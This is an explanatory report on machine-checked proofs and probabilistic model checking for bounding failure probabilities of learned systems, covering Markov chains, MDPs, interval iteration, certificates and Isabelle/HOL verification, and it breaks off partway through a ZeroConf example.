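# Machine-checked proofs and model checking for unbounded probabilistic safety of learned systems

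## What does it mean to bound a learned system's probability of failure without limit?

Probabilistic verification is a branch of computer science that establishes, by calculation or proof, how likely a system is to fail. The system might be a network protocol that relies on random delays, an airbag controller with parts that wear out, or a robot whose camera sometimes misses an obstacle. The analyst writes a mathematical description of the system, called a formal model, and then establishes a claim about that model, such as "the probability of ever crashing is at most 0.1".

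This work uses probabilistic model checkers, which compute probabilities for a given finite model, and proof assistants, which let people write mathematical proofs and check every step mechanically. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the first model-checking algorithms to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to verify randomised algorithms that were hard to reason about. Researchers have since applied the method to pacemakers, spacecraft designs and mobile robots. The paper lists components built by machine learning among the challenges that robotics now raises. Here, a learned system is one in which a policy, a component or the probabilities themselves come from training or data.

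### A robot with three states

A Markov chain is a set of states in which the probability of moving to each next state is fixed and depends only on the current state. For example, a delivery robot might have three states, running, docked and crashed. At each step, a running robot keeps running with probability 0.90, docks with probability 0.09 and crashes with probability 0.01. Once it docks or crashes, it stays in that state forever.

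A run is an infinite sequence of states, such as running, running, docked, docked and so on. In many chains every individual run has probability zero, because the product of its step probabilities tends to zero. Katoen's *Model Checking Meets Probability* explains the standard solution, which is to assign probabilities to sets of runs that begin with the same finite sequence of states. For example, the set of all runs that begin with running, running, crashed has probability 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009.

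The reachability probability is the probability that a run ever enters a given set of states, here the unsafe ones. (The literature calls them "goal" states even when the goal is a crash.) Hartmanns and Modderman (2026), in *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models*, define it as the total probability of all infinite runs that contain such a state. For a finite chain they show that it equals a sum over finite paths, each of which stops on first reaching the set. For the robot the sum is

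0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.9² × 0.01 + … = 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1.

With a limit of k steps, the sum stops early and equals 0.1 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ), which is about 0.065 for ten steps and 0.0995 for fifty.

Now let the robot choose its speed. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a Markov chain in which an agent or an adversary chooses among actions at each state. The choice matters only while the robot runs:

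| Action while running | Keeps running | Docks | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Slow | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

A policy is the rule that picks the action. Fixing a policy removes the choice and turns the MDP back into a Markov chain. "Always fast" gives the chain above, with a crash probability of 0.1. "Always slow" gives 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05. Going slowly cuts the risk per step to a tenth but only halves the overall risk, because the slow robot averages fifty steps on the road and the fast one ten. Every policy, including one that switches speeds, has a crash probability between 0.05 and 0.1.

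Most tools state such requirements precisely in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). Hansson and Jonsson (1994) introduced it in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability* for requirements such as a 98% chance that a service follows a request within two seconds. Its central operator is "until". A run satisfies "a until b" if b holds at some state and a holds at every earlier state. The time-bounded version also requires b to hold within a stated number of steps. The unbounded version has no step limit, and *Bounded Satisfiability for PCTL* (2012) treats it as the bounded version with a limit of infinity.

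For the fast robot, the formula P≤0.07 [running U≤10 crashed] is true because the probability of a crash within ten steps is about 0.065. Without the "≤10", the formula is false because the probability of ever crashing is 0.1. The manual of the model checker PRISM specifies that an upper bound on an MDP must hold for every policy. The unbounded formula is therefore false for the robot that can choose its speed, even though it would be true for a robot that always goes slowly.

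### What the two programs take in and give out

A probabilistic model checker takes a finite model and a property, and returns either a yes or no or the probability itself. The user normally writes the model in a compact modelling language, and the program expands it into an explicit set of states and transitions, then solves equations over them. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, demonstrate this with the model checker Storm on a children's board game where players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The full game has 22,469 states. Storm computes that the highest achievable probability of winning is 0.6314, and can also return a policy that achieves it. The user doesn't have to argue that the number is right. But the result applies only to a game with that amount of fruit, so a larger orchard needs a new model and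 a new computation.

A proof assistant takes in definitions, a statement and a proof, and returns either a theorem or an error message. In Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the user gives the high-level steps and the program fills in the details down to the axioms. Only a small part of the program, the kernel, can produce theorems, so a bug in the much larger remainder can make a valid proof fail but cannot get an invalid one accepted. Lean, another proof assistant, has the same design. These programs generally can't find the bound on their own, so a person or an AI system has to propose one, such as 0.1, and supply the reasons it holds. This can take considerable work because statements about sets of infinite runs need a formal theory of measure and probability, as *Interactive verification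 of Markov chains* (2012) notes. Hartmanns and Modderman avoided most of that theory by working with finite paths, but still found that proving their infinite sums converge was the hardest and slowest part.

### Unlimited time

"Unbounded" can refer to running time, the size of the system or the number of states. The robot's figure of 0.1 is unbounded only in time, because it covers every future step of one robot with three states.

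A system's hazard is its probability of failing at each step, given that it has not failed already. If the hazard is always 10⁻⁶, whatever has happened before, the system survives a million steps with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 0.37, so it fails with probability about 0.63. Over unlimited time it fails with probability 1. A smaller constant hazard delays failure, but as long as it is above zero, the only upper bound on the probability of failure over unlimited time is the trivial bound of 1.

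Suppose instead that the hazard at step k is 10⁻⁶/k². The probability of ever failing is at most the sum of the hazards, which is 10⁻⁶ × π²/6, or about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶. In general, if every hazard is below 1, the probability of surviving forever is positive exactly when the hazards have a finite sum. Hazards can shrink towards zero without meeting this condition. With a hazard of 10⁻⁶/k, the sum grows without limit, so failure is again certain eventually, but the system would need a number of steps with about 301,000 digits before it was more likely than not to have failed. In such a case, a bound on the probability of failure within a stated lifetime is more useful than the correct result that the system will eventually fail with probability 1.

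In a chain with finitely many states, the hazard cannot fade with the step count in this way, because its states would have to record the step count. The probability of ever crashing is below 1 only if the system can reach, without crashing first, a set of safe states that it never leaves. Suppose instead that some path leads to a crash from every state the system can reach. Because there are finitely many states, there is a number of steps m and a probability ε > 0 such that the system crashes within m steps with probability at least ε, wherever it starts. The probability of avoiding a crash for j successive stretches of m steps is then at most (1 − ε)ʲ, which tends to zero as j grows. Katoen gives the more general result that, with probability 1, a run of a finite chain ends in a set of states from which there is no exit.

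The model assumes that the robot stays safe once it reaches the dock, so 0.1 is the risk for a single outing. If the owner sends the robot out again each morning, the risks accumulate, and a fast robot is more likely than not to have crashed by its seventh outing (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). A bound with no time limit is useful for a mission that ends, but it does not cover an unlimited series of missions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues observe that engineers of safety-critical systems tend to choose continuous-time chains, in which the delay between moves is itself random, when they want a rate of failure over a specified period rather than the probability of failure at any point.

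### Unlimited size

A parameterised family is an infinite collection of systems of the same design, one for each value of a size parameter such as the number of hosts on a network. The claim has to cover an unlimited number of systems, although each may be finite and run for a limited time.

If a system fails whenever any of its n components fails, and each component fails independently with probability 10⁻⁴, then the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ. With 100 components, that probability is 0.99507%, which meets a requirement of at most 1%. Adding one more component raises it to 1.00497%, which exceeds the limit. An engineer who checked every size from 1 to 100 would find that each met the requirement, but would be wrong to conclude that larger systems do too.

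The arithmetic and the remedy are the same as for a constant hazard, with components in place of steps. If the designer can make each component more reliable as the system grows, say with a failure probability of 0.01/n, the 1% limit holds at every size. A redundant system that fails only when all n components fail even gets safer as it grows. Whether a bound holds as the system grows therefore depends on the design, and checking a list of sizes doesn't settle it. A proof can leave n as a symbol, while an ordinary model checker needs a specific number.

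People use small cases to decide what is worth proving. Kwiatkowska and colleagues write that in 2005 McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting configurations of a self-stabilising network protocol take longest to settle. Model checking supported the conjecture, which was proved more than ten years later.

### Unlimited states

A single system of fixed design can also have infinitely many states. This happens when its state includes a counter with no maximum, such as the number of jobs waiting in a queue. It also happens when the state includes a position on a line, which has so many possible values that even an infinite list could not include them all.

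Most of the definitions still apply when a system has infinitely many states. Katoen notes that the probability of reaching a set of states is well defined in any Markov chain with countably many states, whether finite or infinite. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) defines PCTL over the same chains. *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (2009) extends the logic to uncountable state spaces, such as those with continuous positions.

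Exhaustive exploration fails when a chain has infinitely many states. Storm's Python library builds a model by following every transition to every new state, which may never finish if the model has an unlimited counter. Volk and colleagues leave the user to ensure that the state space is finite, with a configurable cap on its size as a safeguard. PRISM accepts integer variables without a range for a few kinds of analysis, mainly simulation, and can build the full model only if finitely many states are reachable. For an infinite chain, the bound has to come from an argument that covers all states at once.

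The same language model can fall on either side of this line. It writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, describe this as a Markov chain in which each state is the prompt plus the text so far. The number of states is finite if the text has a maximum length and countably infinite otherwise. Even a finite chain can be too large to explore in full. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, so Kapoor and colleagues explore only the likelier continuations.

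### Where learning enters

Training or data can supply the policy, a component inside the model, or the transition probabilities. Each leaves a different part of the safety claim open to error.

For a learned policy, an engineer writes the MDP by hand and training produces the rule that picks the actions. One might then want a bound for that particular policy or a bound for every policy. If training has produced a robot that always goes slowly, the chain for that policy gives a crash probability of 0.05, while the bound for every policy is 0.1. The weaker bound can be proved without examining the neural network, and it remains valid after retraining. But if the MDP allows a policy that drives straight into a wall, the bound for every policy is 1.

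Bounding a particular policy's probability of failure requires knowing what the policy does in each state. This is simplest when the policy is memoryless, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. If the choice also depends on earlier events, the relevant memory must be included in the state, which makes the model larger. The policy may be a large language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb studied memoryless policies of this kind in 2025, and *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) cites their work.

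A learned component sits inside a model that is otherwise hand-built. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a framework that accounts for the uncertainty of deep-learning perception when verifying a whole system. Its applications are mobile robots and a system that manages driver attentiveness in shared-control cars. In the simplest version, a single error rate represents the network. If the fast robot meets an obstacle on 10% of its steps and its image classifier misses one obstacle in ten, the crash probability per step is 0.01, as in the table. If the classifier misses one in five, the crash probability per step is 0.02, and with docking unchanged the probability of ever crashing rises from 0.1 to 0.02 / 0.11, or about 0.18. The model treats misses as independent, but a real classifier that misses a glass door once may well miss it again on the next step.

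Finally, the transition probabilities may be estimates. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe models inferred from records, including records of app use, passes and shots in professional football, and exchanges between participants in US Supreme Court cases. Both PRISM and Storm accept an interval in place of an exact probability, and compute the best and worst results that the intervals permit. When Volk and colleagues replaced the board game's dice probabilities of 1/6 with intervals from 5/36 to 7/36, the best winning probability of 0.6314 became a range from 0.4315 to 0.7961. They remark that this small change in the dice matters much more than how the player plays.

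One system can combine all of these, with a trained policy acting on the output of a trained classifier in a model fitted to logs.

### What "certified" means

A certified bound depends on a model, on assumptions that connect the model to the system, and on a checker that somebody has to trust. For the fast robot, the bound on the probability of ever crashing is 0.1, and the model is the three-state chain. The assumptions are that the probabilities do not change over time, that only the current state affects the next step, and that a docked robot stays docked. The checker may be a model checker's numerical code or a proof assistant's kernel.

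Some bounds come with a certificate, which is data that a simpler procedure can use to check the bound. Here the certificate can assign 0.1 to running, 0 to docked and 1 to crashed. The number for running passes the check because it is at least the average of the numbers one step later, 0.90 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.1. If non-negative numbers pass this test at every state and are at least 1 at every unsafe state, each number is an upper bound on the probability of ever failing from its state. Someone can check the certificate without trusting, or even having, the program that found it.

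Certificates and small kernels both reduce how much people must take on trust. Hartmanns and Modderman present their own work as such a reduction, from about six dense pages of proofs that only human readers had checked to proofs that rest on Isabelle's kernel. It then matters much less who or what wrote a proof. Lean's documentation describes a procedure for high-risk cases, such as unaligned AI. A trusted person writes the theorem statement, and a tool builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel or an independent checker, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one requested.

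The condition in the documentation is that the trusted statement must be correct, which no kernel can test. For example, if the statement describes a robot that stays in its dock, the kernel will still accept the proof even if the owner sends the robot out every morning.

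## How does a model checker compute such a probability for one fixed system, and can its answer be trusted?

For the fast robot, adding up the probabilities of an infinite series of paths gave a crash probability of 0.1. Listing paths doesn't work for a system with millions of states, so a model checker treats the probability of failure from each state as an unknown and solves for all the unknowns together.

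### Writing the equations

The program first checks which transitions are possible, regardless of their probabilities. It works backwards from the failure states and marks every state from which some path leads to failure. Failure states get the value 1 and unmarked states get 0. For the formula "a until b", any state where neither a nor b holds also gets 0, because a run that enters it violates the formula. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes this kind of graph analysis, which also finds states whose probability is exactly 1.

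Each remaining state then gets an equation that sets its value equal to the average of the values one step later, weighted by the transition probabilities. If r is the value for the fast robot while it is running, then r = 0.9r + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1, so r = 0.1. The graph search has to come first because a docked robot stays docked forever, so the same rule gives it the equation d = d, which every number satisfies. Setting d to 0 beforehand leaves only one solution.

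If the robot can choose its speed, the worst-case value satisfies a Bellman equation, which takes the largest average that any action offers:

r = max(0.9r + 0.01, 0.98r + 0.001).

The equations for the best case use a minimum in place of the maximum. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* lists linear programming, policy iteration and value iteration as the standard ways to solve such equations.

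Linear programming finds the smallest r that is at least as large as both averages. The fast action requires r ≥ 0.1 and the slow action requires r ≥ 0.05, so the answer is 0.1. Policy iteration starts with some policy, solves its linear equations, and then checks whether any action would raise the crash probability. "Always slow" gives 0.05. Taking one fast step first would give 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.055, which is higher, so the method switches to "always fast" and gets 0.1. Taking one slow step first would then give only 0.099, so it stops.

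Value iteration starts with 0 for every state except the failure states and repeatedly recalculates the right-hand sides. For the robot it produces 0.01, 0.019, 0.0271 and so on. The number after k rounds is exactly the highest probability of a crash within k steps, so for a property with a limit of k steps, value iteration can stop after k rounds. Without a limit, the numbers climb towards the answer but may never reach it. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, most tools still use value iteration because it is fast and handles large models.

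### State explosion

Each equation is simple, but a system made of several parts has a state for every combination of its parts' states. Twenty robots with three states each have 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Storing one eight-byte number per state would take 28 gigabytes, before storing any transitions. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP, which grows exponentially with the number of parts, a problem known as state explosion.

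In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) tested their implementation on models with between 10⁶ and 10⁸ states, using a desktop processor and 128 gigabytes of memory, which gives an idea of what is practical. A model of sixteen robots, with 43 million states, would fall in that range, but a model of seventeen, with 129 million, would not.

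The modeller can sometimes avoid the problem. If the twenty robots are identical and independent, and only the number of crashes matters, the modeller can record just how many robots are running, docked and crashed, which takes 231 states. But someone then has to justify the claim that the robots are interchangeable.

### Stopping too early

The traditional rule stops value iteration when two successive rounds differ by less than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the fast robot's calculation stops after 89 rounds with an error of about 8.5 × 10⁻⁶. That is more than eight times the threshold but probably harmless.

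This rule can stop the program too early because it measures how much the estimate changed in the last round, not how far the estimate is from the true probability. Suppose a machine fails at each step with probability 10⁻⁷, becomes permanently safe with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stays as it is. Failure and safety are equally likely, so the probability of ever failing is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and reaches 10⁻⁷ after one round. That change is below 10⁻⁶, so the program stops and returns an answer that is too small by a factor of five million.

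Some tools use a relative threshold, stopping when a round adds less than a set fraction of the total so far. With a threshold of one millionth, the program runs for about 912,000 rounds and stops near 0.083.

| Method | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, absolute threshold 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.0000001 |
| Value iteration, relative threshold 10⁻⁶ | about 912,000 | about 0.083 |
| Interval iteration, gap of 10⁻⁶ | about 69 million | 0.4999995 to 0.5000005 |
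| Solving the equation directly | none | 0.5 |

A smaller threshold doesn't solve the problem in general. An absolute threshold of 10⁻⁸ gives 0.45 for this machine, but fails again if both probabilities are 10⁻⁹. Value iteration approaches the failure probability from below, so stopping early also makes the system look safer than it is. With the larger threshold, this machine would wrongly pass a requirement that it fail with probability at most 1%.

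*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reported that both PRISM and Storm used value iteration by default, and that the problem affected practical benchmarks as well as contrived examples. Until a few years before *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), nobody knew a stopping rule with a guarantee, even for reachability, and every implementation was best-effort.

### Closing in from both sides

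Interval iteration corrects the stopping rule by running a second sequence of values, the upper bounds, which start at 1 everywhere except in states already known to be safe. Each round raises the lower bounds and reduces the upper bounds, and the true probability always lies between them. The program can stop when the gap is as small as the user requires.

For the machine above, the gap after k rounds is (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷)ᵏ, which first falls to 10⁻⁶ after about 69 million rounds because most runs stay undecided for a very long time. If the program has to stop early, it returns a wide interval rather than a wrong number. After ten million rounds, for example, the interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.57.

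*Sound Value Iteration* avoids much of this wait by also computing the probability that a run is still undecided after k steps. In the example, 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the runs are decided in the first step, and half of those are failures. The remaining runs are all back in the same state, where the same split applies, so the failure probability must be 0.5. Larger models have many undecided states with different failure probabilities, so the method gives bounds instead of an immediate answer.

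Upper and lower bounds also let a program leave part of a large model unexplored. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* explains that the program can apply the updates to regions chosen by a heuristic until the bounds at the initial state are close enough. A bad choice of regions wastes time but doesn't make the bounds wrong.

### Policies that can wait forever

Interval iteration can still get stuck on an MDP. Suppose that the running robot can also wait, which leaves it running with probability 1. Waiting doesn't change the highest possible crash probability, which is still 0.1, but the equation becomes

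r = max(r, 0.9r + 0.01, 0.98r + 0.001).

Every number from 0.1 to 1 solves it. The lower sequence converges to 0.1 as before. The upper sequence starts at 1 and stays there because waiting always preserves the current value, so the gap between the two sequences never falls below 0.9.

The lowest possible crash probability has the same problem. It is now 0, since a robot that always waits never crashes. But the upper sequence stops falling at 0.05, the crash probability for "always slow".

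The cause is an end component, a set of states and actions within which a policy can keep the system forever and still move it between any two of the states. Here the running state and the waiting action form one. The model checker has to remove end components before it iterates, and the correct way to remove them depends on the question.

For the lowest probability of failure, a policy can stay in the component and never fail, so the program gives every state in it except the failure state the value 0. For the highest probability, a policy may need to leave. It can reach any state of the component with probability 1, and therefore use any exit, so all the states share one value. The program merges them into a single state and deletes the actions that only lead back to it. If no exit remains, the merged state gets 0. Without the waiting action, the robot's upper sequence falls again, and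 the gap closes to 10⁻⁶ after 225 rounds.

Once the end components are gone, convergence follows from a counting argument, which Kohlen and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL. They arrange the states in levels above the final states. Under any policy, each step moves the system to a lower level with probability at least η, the smallest transition probability in the model. With I levels, the system therefore reaches a final state within I steps with probability at least ηᴵ. As in the previous section's argument about finite chains, the probability that it has not reached one after nI steps is then at most (1 − ηᴵ)ⁿ.

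This bound is often far too high to predict a running time. For the two-way machine it is 138 million rounds, twice the number needed. With ten levels and a smallest probability of 0.01, it is about 10²² rounds. Kohlen and colleagues report that most models converge much faster than the theorem guarantees.

### Rounding

The arithmetic so far has been exact, but model checkers usually compute with floating-point numbers, which take a fixed amount of memory and have about sixteen significant digits in the common double-precision format. Each operation may round its result.

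A tiny error can change a yes-or-no answer. The fast robot meets the limit of 0.1 exactly, so an upward error in the last digit would make the program reject it. Rounding can also invalidate interval iteration's guarantee by pushing a lower value just above the true probability or an upper value just below it.

Directed rounding prevents this. Modern processors can round every result down or every result up, so the program rounds down when it computes lower bounds and up when it computes upper bounds. However, the two sequences may then stop moving before they meet. In the two-way machine, they stall roughly 10⁻⁹ apart because the next improvement is too small for the format to represent, so the program would never reach a requested gap of 10⁻¹².

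### Errors in the remedies

Schäffeler (2025), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, groups the possible causes of a wrong answer from a model checker into programming errors, unsound algorithms, rounding, and faults in third-party software such as linear-programming solvers. Some of these problems were found in methods meant to make the answers reliable.

Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration omits a detail, which shows up on only one of the 78 models in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, the field's standard collection. They also report that mcsta, a model checker from the Modest Toolset, had an implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards (the average cost or gain that a system accumulates) that never finished on some inputs.

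Testing a model checker on the standard collection of models could miss some errors. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that the collection contains no models with non-trivial end components. A tool could handle these components wrongly and still pass every test, so the team added 71 models from elsewhere.

### Proving the program correct

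In 2012 researchers used Isabelle/HOL to prove that the standard algorithm for checking PCTL formulas on Markov chains is sound and complete. Their proof covered finite chains given by their transition probabilities, but not MDPs, which also involve choices. Verified algorithms for MDP planning followed, usually for discounted rewards, where later gains count for less. The executable ones used exact arithmetic, which Kohlen and colleagues say made them too slow to compete with ordinary tools.

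Kohlen and colleagues set out to verify a program that people would want to run. They first defined interval iteration on exact real numbers and proved that its bounds are correct and converge. To do this, they had to prove that removing end components preserves the lowest probability, which the original paper had only asserted.

They then replaced the mathematical objects with efficient ones, one step at a time, and proved at each step that the bounds still held. Arrays replaced the abstract MDP, and floating-point numbers with directed rounding replaced the reals. The result is a program in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers translate into machine code.

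Directed rounding kept the proof manageable because the proof didn't have to estimate the size of any rounding error. It only had to show that a lower bound stays a lower bound. This works for the operations that interval iteration needs if the numbers are not negative. With negative numbers it can fail, since −2 is a lower bound for 1, but its square, 4, is not a lower bound for the square of 1.

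With this design, users also don't have to trust the stopping rule, because the bounds are correct after any number of rounds. A mistake in the stopping test could make the interval too wide or waste time, but could not make it exclude the true probability. The final theorem therefore guarantees only the bounds, and convergence in floating-point arithmetic is left to experiment.

In those experiments, the verified code ran about as fast as two unverified versions in mcsta, and the gap narrowed to 10⁻⁶ within the ten-minute time limit on all 49 benchmark instances. The verified code used on average 20% more memory than the version with ordinary rounding, although Kohlen and colleagues suspect that this comes from the way mcsta calls outside code. The timings cover only interval iteration, not building the model or removing end components. Within those limits, this is good evidence that verifying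 a model checker's code doesn't have to make it slower.

### Checking the answer instead

Chatterjee and colleagues leave the model checker unverified and verify a smaller program that checks its answers. The model checker supplies a certificate with a number x(s) for each state s, such as the 0.1, 0 and 1 that the previous section gave to running, docked and crashed. Write B(x) for the result of one round of value iteration applied to these numbers. The certificate is valid for an upper bound if

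B(x) ≤ x at every state.

In an MDP, the check takes the maximum over actions if the bound has to hold for every policy.

The inequality is enough because value iteration that starts from 0 everywhere never rises above x. The starting values are at most x, and B preserves order, so after one round the values are at most B(x), which is at most x. The same argument applies to every later round. Value iteration converges to the true probability, which is therefore also at most x.

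For the two-way machine, 0.5 passes this test in a single calculation, since 10⁻⁷ + (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷) × 0.5 = 0.5. The wrong answers from the early stopping rules fail it. For instance, a claimed bound of 10⁻⁷ rises to almost 2 × 10⁻⁷ after one round, so the checker rejects it.

End components cause no difficulty for upper bounds. If the robot can wait, waiting leaves the value at 0.1, a fast step gives 0.1 and a slow step gives 0.099. None of these exceeds 0.1, so the certificate is still valid. This is convenient for safety, where the main claim is that no policy's probability of failure exceeds a certain bound.

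Lower bounds are useful for proving that a system violates its requirement, but reversing the inequality to B(x) ≥ x is not enough to establish one. For a docked robot that never crashes, x could assign a crash probability of 1, and applying B once would leave that value unchanged.

Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second number for each state, a rank, which bounds its distance from failure. The rank must be finite wherever the claimed lower bound is above 0. The docked robot's rank would have to be at least one more than itself, so it can only be infinite, and the check fails. For the highest probability in an MDP, the rank may use only actions that preserve the claimed value. If the claimed crash probability is 1 for the robot that can wait, the only such action is waiting, which never brings it closer to a crash. If the claimed probability is 0.1, a fast step also qualifies and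 can lead directly to a crash, so the rank can be 1.

They proved the certificate rules in Isabelle/HOL and used its code generator to produce a checker that computes with exact fractions. They also changed Storm to produce certificates. Ordinary floating-point interval iteration often failed to produce valid ones, because rounding broke the inequality at some state even when the numbers were very close to correct. Directed rounding helped, as did blending each new value with a little of the old one, which gives the numbers some slack but slows convergence.

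Exact policy iteration and the best version of interval iteration together certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances, or about 89%. Neither method was better on every model. The checks also exposed bugs in the new code written to add certificates to Storm.

| | Verified program | Verified checker |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Kohlen and colleagues | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| Model checker | mcsta | Storm |
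| Arithmetic | Floating point with directed rounding | Exact fractions in the checker |
| Completed | 49 of 49 instances | 396 of 447 instances |
| Model size | 10⁶ to 10⁸ states | Certificate usually within a minute up to 10⁵ states; usually times out above 10⁷ |
| Time limit | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Memory | 128 GB | 16 GB |

The verified program handled larger models, but the table overstates the difference because its benchmarks had already passed through model construction and it had eight times as much memory. Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as ordinary model checking with exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long with interval iteration. The verified checker itself usually finished within 30 seconds for models of up to about a million states, and spent much of that time reading the input file.

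With certificates, developers can keep changing the model checker without repeating any proofs. Kohlen and colleagues point out that in their own approach, a change to the verified algorithm needs a new proof. But a certificate contains numbers for every state and the checker has to read the whole MDP, so certification can't benefit from a method that leaves most of the model unexplored. Chatterjee and colleagues list partial exploration as future work.

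The idea of such a certificate is older than their checker. Schäffeler, who worked on both the verified program and the checker, credits a 2017 Isabelle development by Johannes Hölzl with verified certificates for upper bounds on the highest probability and lower bounds on the lowest. Hölzl's work therefore already covered the basic safety claim, but it included no method for producing certificates and no experiments. Other researchers had proposed certificates that use linear inequalities, but these had no verified checker and originally worked only for MDPs without end components.

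*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends certificates to properties of infinite behaviour, such as a robot returning to its dock infinitely often, and to several such requirements at once. These properties depend on what happens inside end components, so the certificates must also show that the program found and classified the components correctly. The paper also gives a way to extract a smallest part of the MDP that is enough to establish the result, which may help an engineer see where a failure comes from.

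### Shrinking the model with a proof

Another Isabelle development covers path abstraction, which simplifies a Markov chain before or instead of solving its equations. The algorithm chooses a group of states, adds up the probabilities of all paths through the group, and replaces those paths with direct transitions. For the fast robot, it can remove the loop at the running state, so the probability of going from there to a crash becomes 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1 and the probability of going to the dock becomes 0.9.

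Hartmanns and Modderman proved that abstracting a group of states still leaves a valid Markov chain, and that abstracting a small group and then a larger one containing it gives the same result as abstracting the larger group directly. Abstracting all the non-failure states leaves the exact failure probability on the remaining transitions, if there are no transitions between different failure states.

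A partial calculation can be enough to show that a system is unsafe. In one example, the probability that a program divides by zero must not exceed 15%. The most likely single path to that error has probability 12.5%, which is too low to show a violation but doesn't prove the program safe. Abstracting two states produces a path with probability 1/6, or about 16.7%, which shows that the program fails the requirement without any further calculation.

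They verified a mathematical definition of the algorithm in Isabelle and offer it as a basis for efficient code. It covers Markov chains but not MDPs, and there are no running times to compare with the other two projects.

### What users still have to trust

The theorem of Kohlen and colleagues assumes a well-formed MDP whose end components have already been merged or removed. Some of the code that reads the model, builds the MDP and prepares it for interval iteration is still unverified. Kohlen and colleagues had already helped to replace mcsta's search for end components with a verified version, but merging or removing the components had no efficient verified implementation.

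A small piece of unverified code also connects mcsta to the verified program. It takes each probability as a fraction of two 64-bit integers, converts both integers to floating-point numbers and divides them twice, rounding once up and once down. Double-precision numbers can represent every integer only up to 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, so converting a larger integer could itself round in the wrong direction unless the code controls the rounding. Most models probably never use such large integers, but the example shows that a result can depend on unverified code even when the theorem is correct.

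For the certificates, Storm still builds the MDP from the user's file, and unverified code exports it and reads it into the checker. If Storm misreads 0.01 as 0.001, the checker receives the wrong MDP with a valid certificate for it, and confirms a bound that is correct for that MDP but far too low for the one the user wrote. Both projects also depend on Isabelle's kernel, a compiler and the processor.

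The user also has to ask for the right probability. Suppose the robot can go fast or slowly, and the requirement covers every policy. A user who asks for the lowest crash probability instead of the highest can get a valid certificate for 0.05 when the worst case is 0.1. Neither program can determine whether a real robot crashes on one fast step in a hundred or one in fifty.

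## How does a machine-checked proof cover every size at once?

A proof can cover every size of a system by leaving the size as a variable. The usual method is induction, which proves a claim for the smallest size and then shows that if the claim holds for one size, it holds for the next.

Johannes Hölzl and Tobias Nipkow's *Interactive verification of Markov chains* uses Isabelle/HOL in this way to study two network protocols: ZeroConf, which lets a device choose its own network address, and Crowds, which hides who sent a web request. The results hold for every size and running time, but each chain has finitely many states. Neither protocol has a learned part. The proofs are short enough to follow in full, and they can be compared directly with PRISM analyses of the same protocols at fixed sizes.

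### Probabilities of infinite runs

Theorems about infinite runs need probabilities for many sets besides those whose runs share the same beginning. Hölzl's *Markov chains and Markov decision processes in Isabelle/HOL* describes a construction that avoids the hardest part of extending the definition of probability to these other sets.

It is like an infinite stack of independent cards. Each card lists, for every state, a next state drawn at random with the chain's probabilities. On the fast robot's cards, for example, the next state for "running" is "crashed" with probability 0.01, and the next state for "docked" is always "docked".

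A run starts in the running state. The top card's line for that state gives the next state, the second card's line for the new state gives the one after that, and so on. Each stack produces exactly one run, so Hölzl defines the probability of a set of runs as the probability of drawing a stack that produces one of them. Isabelle already had a theory of infinitely many independent draws, so he didn't have to prove again that the probabilities add up correctly.

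The definition implies a one-step equation. For any starting state s and any set A of runs (strictly, any set to which the theory assigns a probability),

Pr(s, A) = Σₜ K(s, t) × Pr(t, {ω : tω ∈ A}).

Here K(s, t) is the probability of moving from s to t, and tω is the run ω with t placed in front. If A is the set of runs with a crash, this gives the fast robot's earlier equation, r = 0.9r + 0.01. A model checker starts from such equations, whereas in Isabelle they are proved as theorems about infinite runs. Hölzl also proved that only one family of probability measures satisfies the one-step equation, so later proofs can use the equation without returning to the cards.

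The 2012 case studies used an earlier version of this theory, which allowed only finitely many states. Hölzl's later version also allows infinitely many.

### The ZeroConf chain

A laptop that joins a network with no central server picks one of 65,024 addresses at random and sends a probe to check whether another device is using it. If a reply arrives, the laptop picks again. If no reply arrives in time, it sends another probe, and after N + 1 probes without a reply it keeps the address. Two devices end up with the same address if the laptop picks an address already in use and the network loses either the probe or the reply all N + 1 times.

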